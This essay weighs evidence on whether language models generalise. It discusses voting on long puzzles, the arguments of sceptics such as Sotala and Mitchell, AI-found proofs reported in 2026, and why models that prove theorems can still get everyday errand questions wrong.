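If a model has a 99% chance of choosing each move correctly, a single call per move would usually go wrong within about a hundred moves. Repeating the call until one answer leads by four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million moves. At that rate, the system would solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, 99% of the time. It did solve the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that do not reason at length. People had divided the task into steps beforehand,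 so the result is evidence about carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

The Apple paper is right that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a long procedure on their own, even when they were given the procedure. Its conclusion is less well supported, because a model can follow a rule correctly at nearly every step and still fail a task with hundreds of steps. Failing such a task therefore does not prove that the model never learned the rule.

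### Could later success change the sceptics' minds?

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* argues that failures on easy tasks, such as a sliding puzzle, suggest that language models cannot handle real novelty. Sotala accepts that training could fix each failure, but thinks models with so much other training should have managed these tasks anyway. Sotala says later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" against this view.

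Taken literally, a rule that counts failures against generalisation but treats passes as irrelevant is inconsistent. If failing a test makes it less likely that models can generalise, passing must make it more likely. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that models can generalise, and expect a model to pass a fresh test 80% of the time if they can and 30% if they cannot. A failure then lowers the probability to 22%, and a pass raises it to 73%.

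The rule makes more sense for a test that developers have already seen. If they train a model on the published puzzle, it will probably pass whether or not it can generalise, so a pass is almost no evidence that it can. This objection does not apply to OpenAI's o1, which solved the sliding puzzle when a reader tried it, because o1 came out before Sotala's post and could not have been trained on it. Problems that developers have not seen would also be a fair test. The view can therefore be refuted, but only if its supporters agree in advance which new successes would count against it.

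Mitchell argues more cautiously in The Yale Review that people who have one skill often have similar ones, but a model may do brilliantly on one problem and fail a closely related one. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." A model can also score highly by relying on the wrong feature. One network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did.

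In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and recommends the kind of controls that psychologists use with babies and animals. Paired tests are one such control. Mitchell's position is easier to defend than Sotala's because it allows for great successes, but for the same reason it makes few predictions about where the next failure will be.

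The Yale linguist Tom McCoy emphasises that models can learn symbolic structure from statistics. Symbolic structure means general rules that apply to any suitable item, as R applies to any letter. According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares the way large models learn such structure from vast amounts of data to a pointillist painting, whose dots form visible patterns only from a distance. The neurons that handle arithmetic by combining many simple patterns are consistent with this comparison.

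The comparison helps explain how rules could emerge from many statistical associations, but it does not show how completely they have emerged in a particular model. McCoy's earlier cipher experiment suggests that a model can have a rule and still be biased towards familiar output.

### Theorems with no stored solution

In autumn 2026, AI systems answered questions that no person had been able to answer. One concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. In October, OpenAI published a computer-checked refutation, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input.

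OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, a proof made with AI appeared for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The systems could not have produced these results by retrieving a stored solution, because none existed. They did use existing mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof relies on earlier human work without properly crediting it. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and whoever does so still has to find the missing part of the proof.

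The Exponential Time Hypothesis is especially relevant to default answers because researchers had assumed it, or a stronger version, in many results about how hard other problems are. A system that only repeated what texts usually say would have treated the hypothesis as true.

These results refute Sotala's broadest doubt, that models of this kind can handle any novel reasoning at all. They also limit what we can infer from DataAlchemy, where small models could not combine two familiar operations in a new way. A new proof has to combine many known steps in a way that nobody has tried. Distance from the training data can predict which problems a model will fail only if researchers measure it before they see the result. Otherwise, even a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than a century could be called close to the training data, because models have trained on so much mathematics.

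Mitchell's description of AI as jagged fits these results as well as it fits the failures.

### Why a system that proves theorems may still get an errand wrong

Language models can seem better at mathematics than at everyday advice partly because we see the two under different conditions. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000. With 5,000 independent attempts and a reliable checker, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one correct proof, and the public sees the proof that passed. Someone who asks about an errand usually sees the model's first answer. Even if errands are far easier for the model than proofs and it answers correctly 95% of the time, it still gives one person in 20 a wrong answer.

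OpenAI's model needed only one attempt to solve the research problem that Quanta Magazine mentions, so repeated attempts are not essential. But a single attempt may still involve a lot of searching, because a long chain of thought can contain many abandoned ideas.

Voting can substitute for a checker, as it did in the million-move puzzle, but only when the model's most common answer is right. If a model correctly recommends driving to the car wash 30% of the time and walking otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of "drive" to 7%. The extra computation makes the model more likely to give its default answer, "walk".

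A theorem also comes with its assumptions written down, and a proof checker rejects any step that relies on something else. The car wash question, by contrast, omits the requirement that decides the answer. On CORE-100, every model was right at least 95% of the time when a clause stated the requirement, which suggests that finding the relevant facts is a large part of the difficulty. It is not the only difficulty, because reasoning models in 2025 also found reasons to dismiss conditions that were stated plainly in altered puzzles.

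The proofs and the errand tests also mostly involve different systems. Anthropic's refutation came from an internal model, while the car wash studies cover only models released by July. The best recent evidence on easy questions is Humanity's First Exam, where the five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The gap between the hardest and easiest tasks is therefore real, but may be smaller for today's leading models than the older studies suggest.

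Lack of practice during training is the explanation researchers could test most directly. Models get more practice at mathematics than at errands partly because a program can mark the answers, but a program can also mark matched pairs like those in CORE-100. Developers could reward correct answers on pairs about prices, opening hours and heavy furniture, then test the model on errands where something has to be at the destination. If lack of practice is the cause, the model should improve on these errands too, and should not start taking the car when the errand is to buy a gift card. It might instead learn only the kinds of pair it practised, as Llama 3.1 8B did when training on the original Alice problem left it unable to solve the version with Bob.
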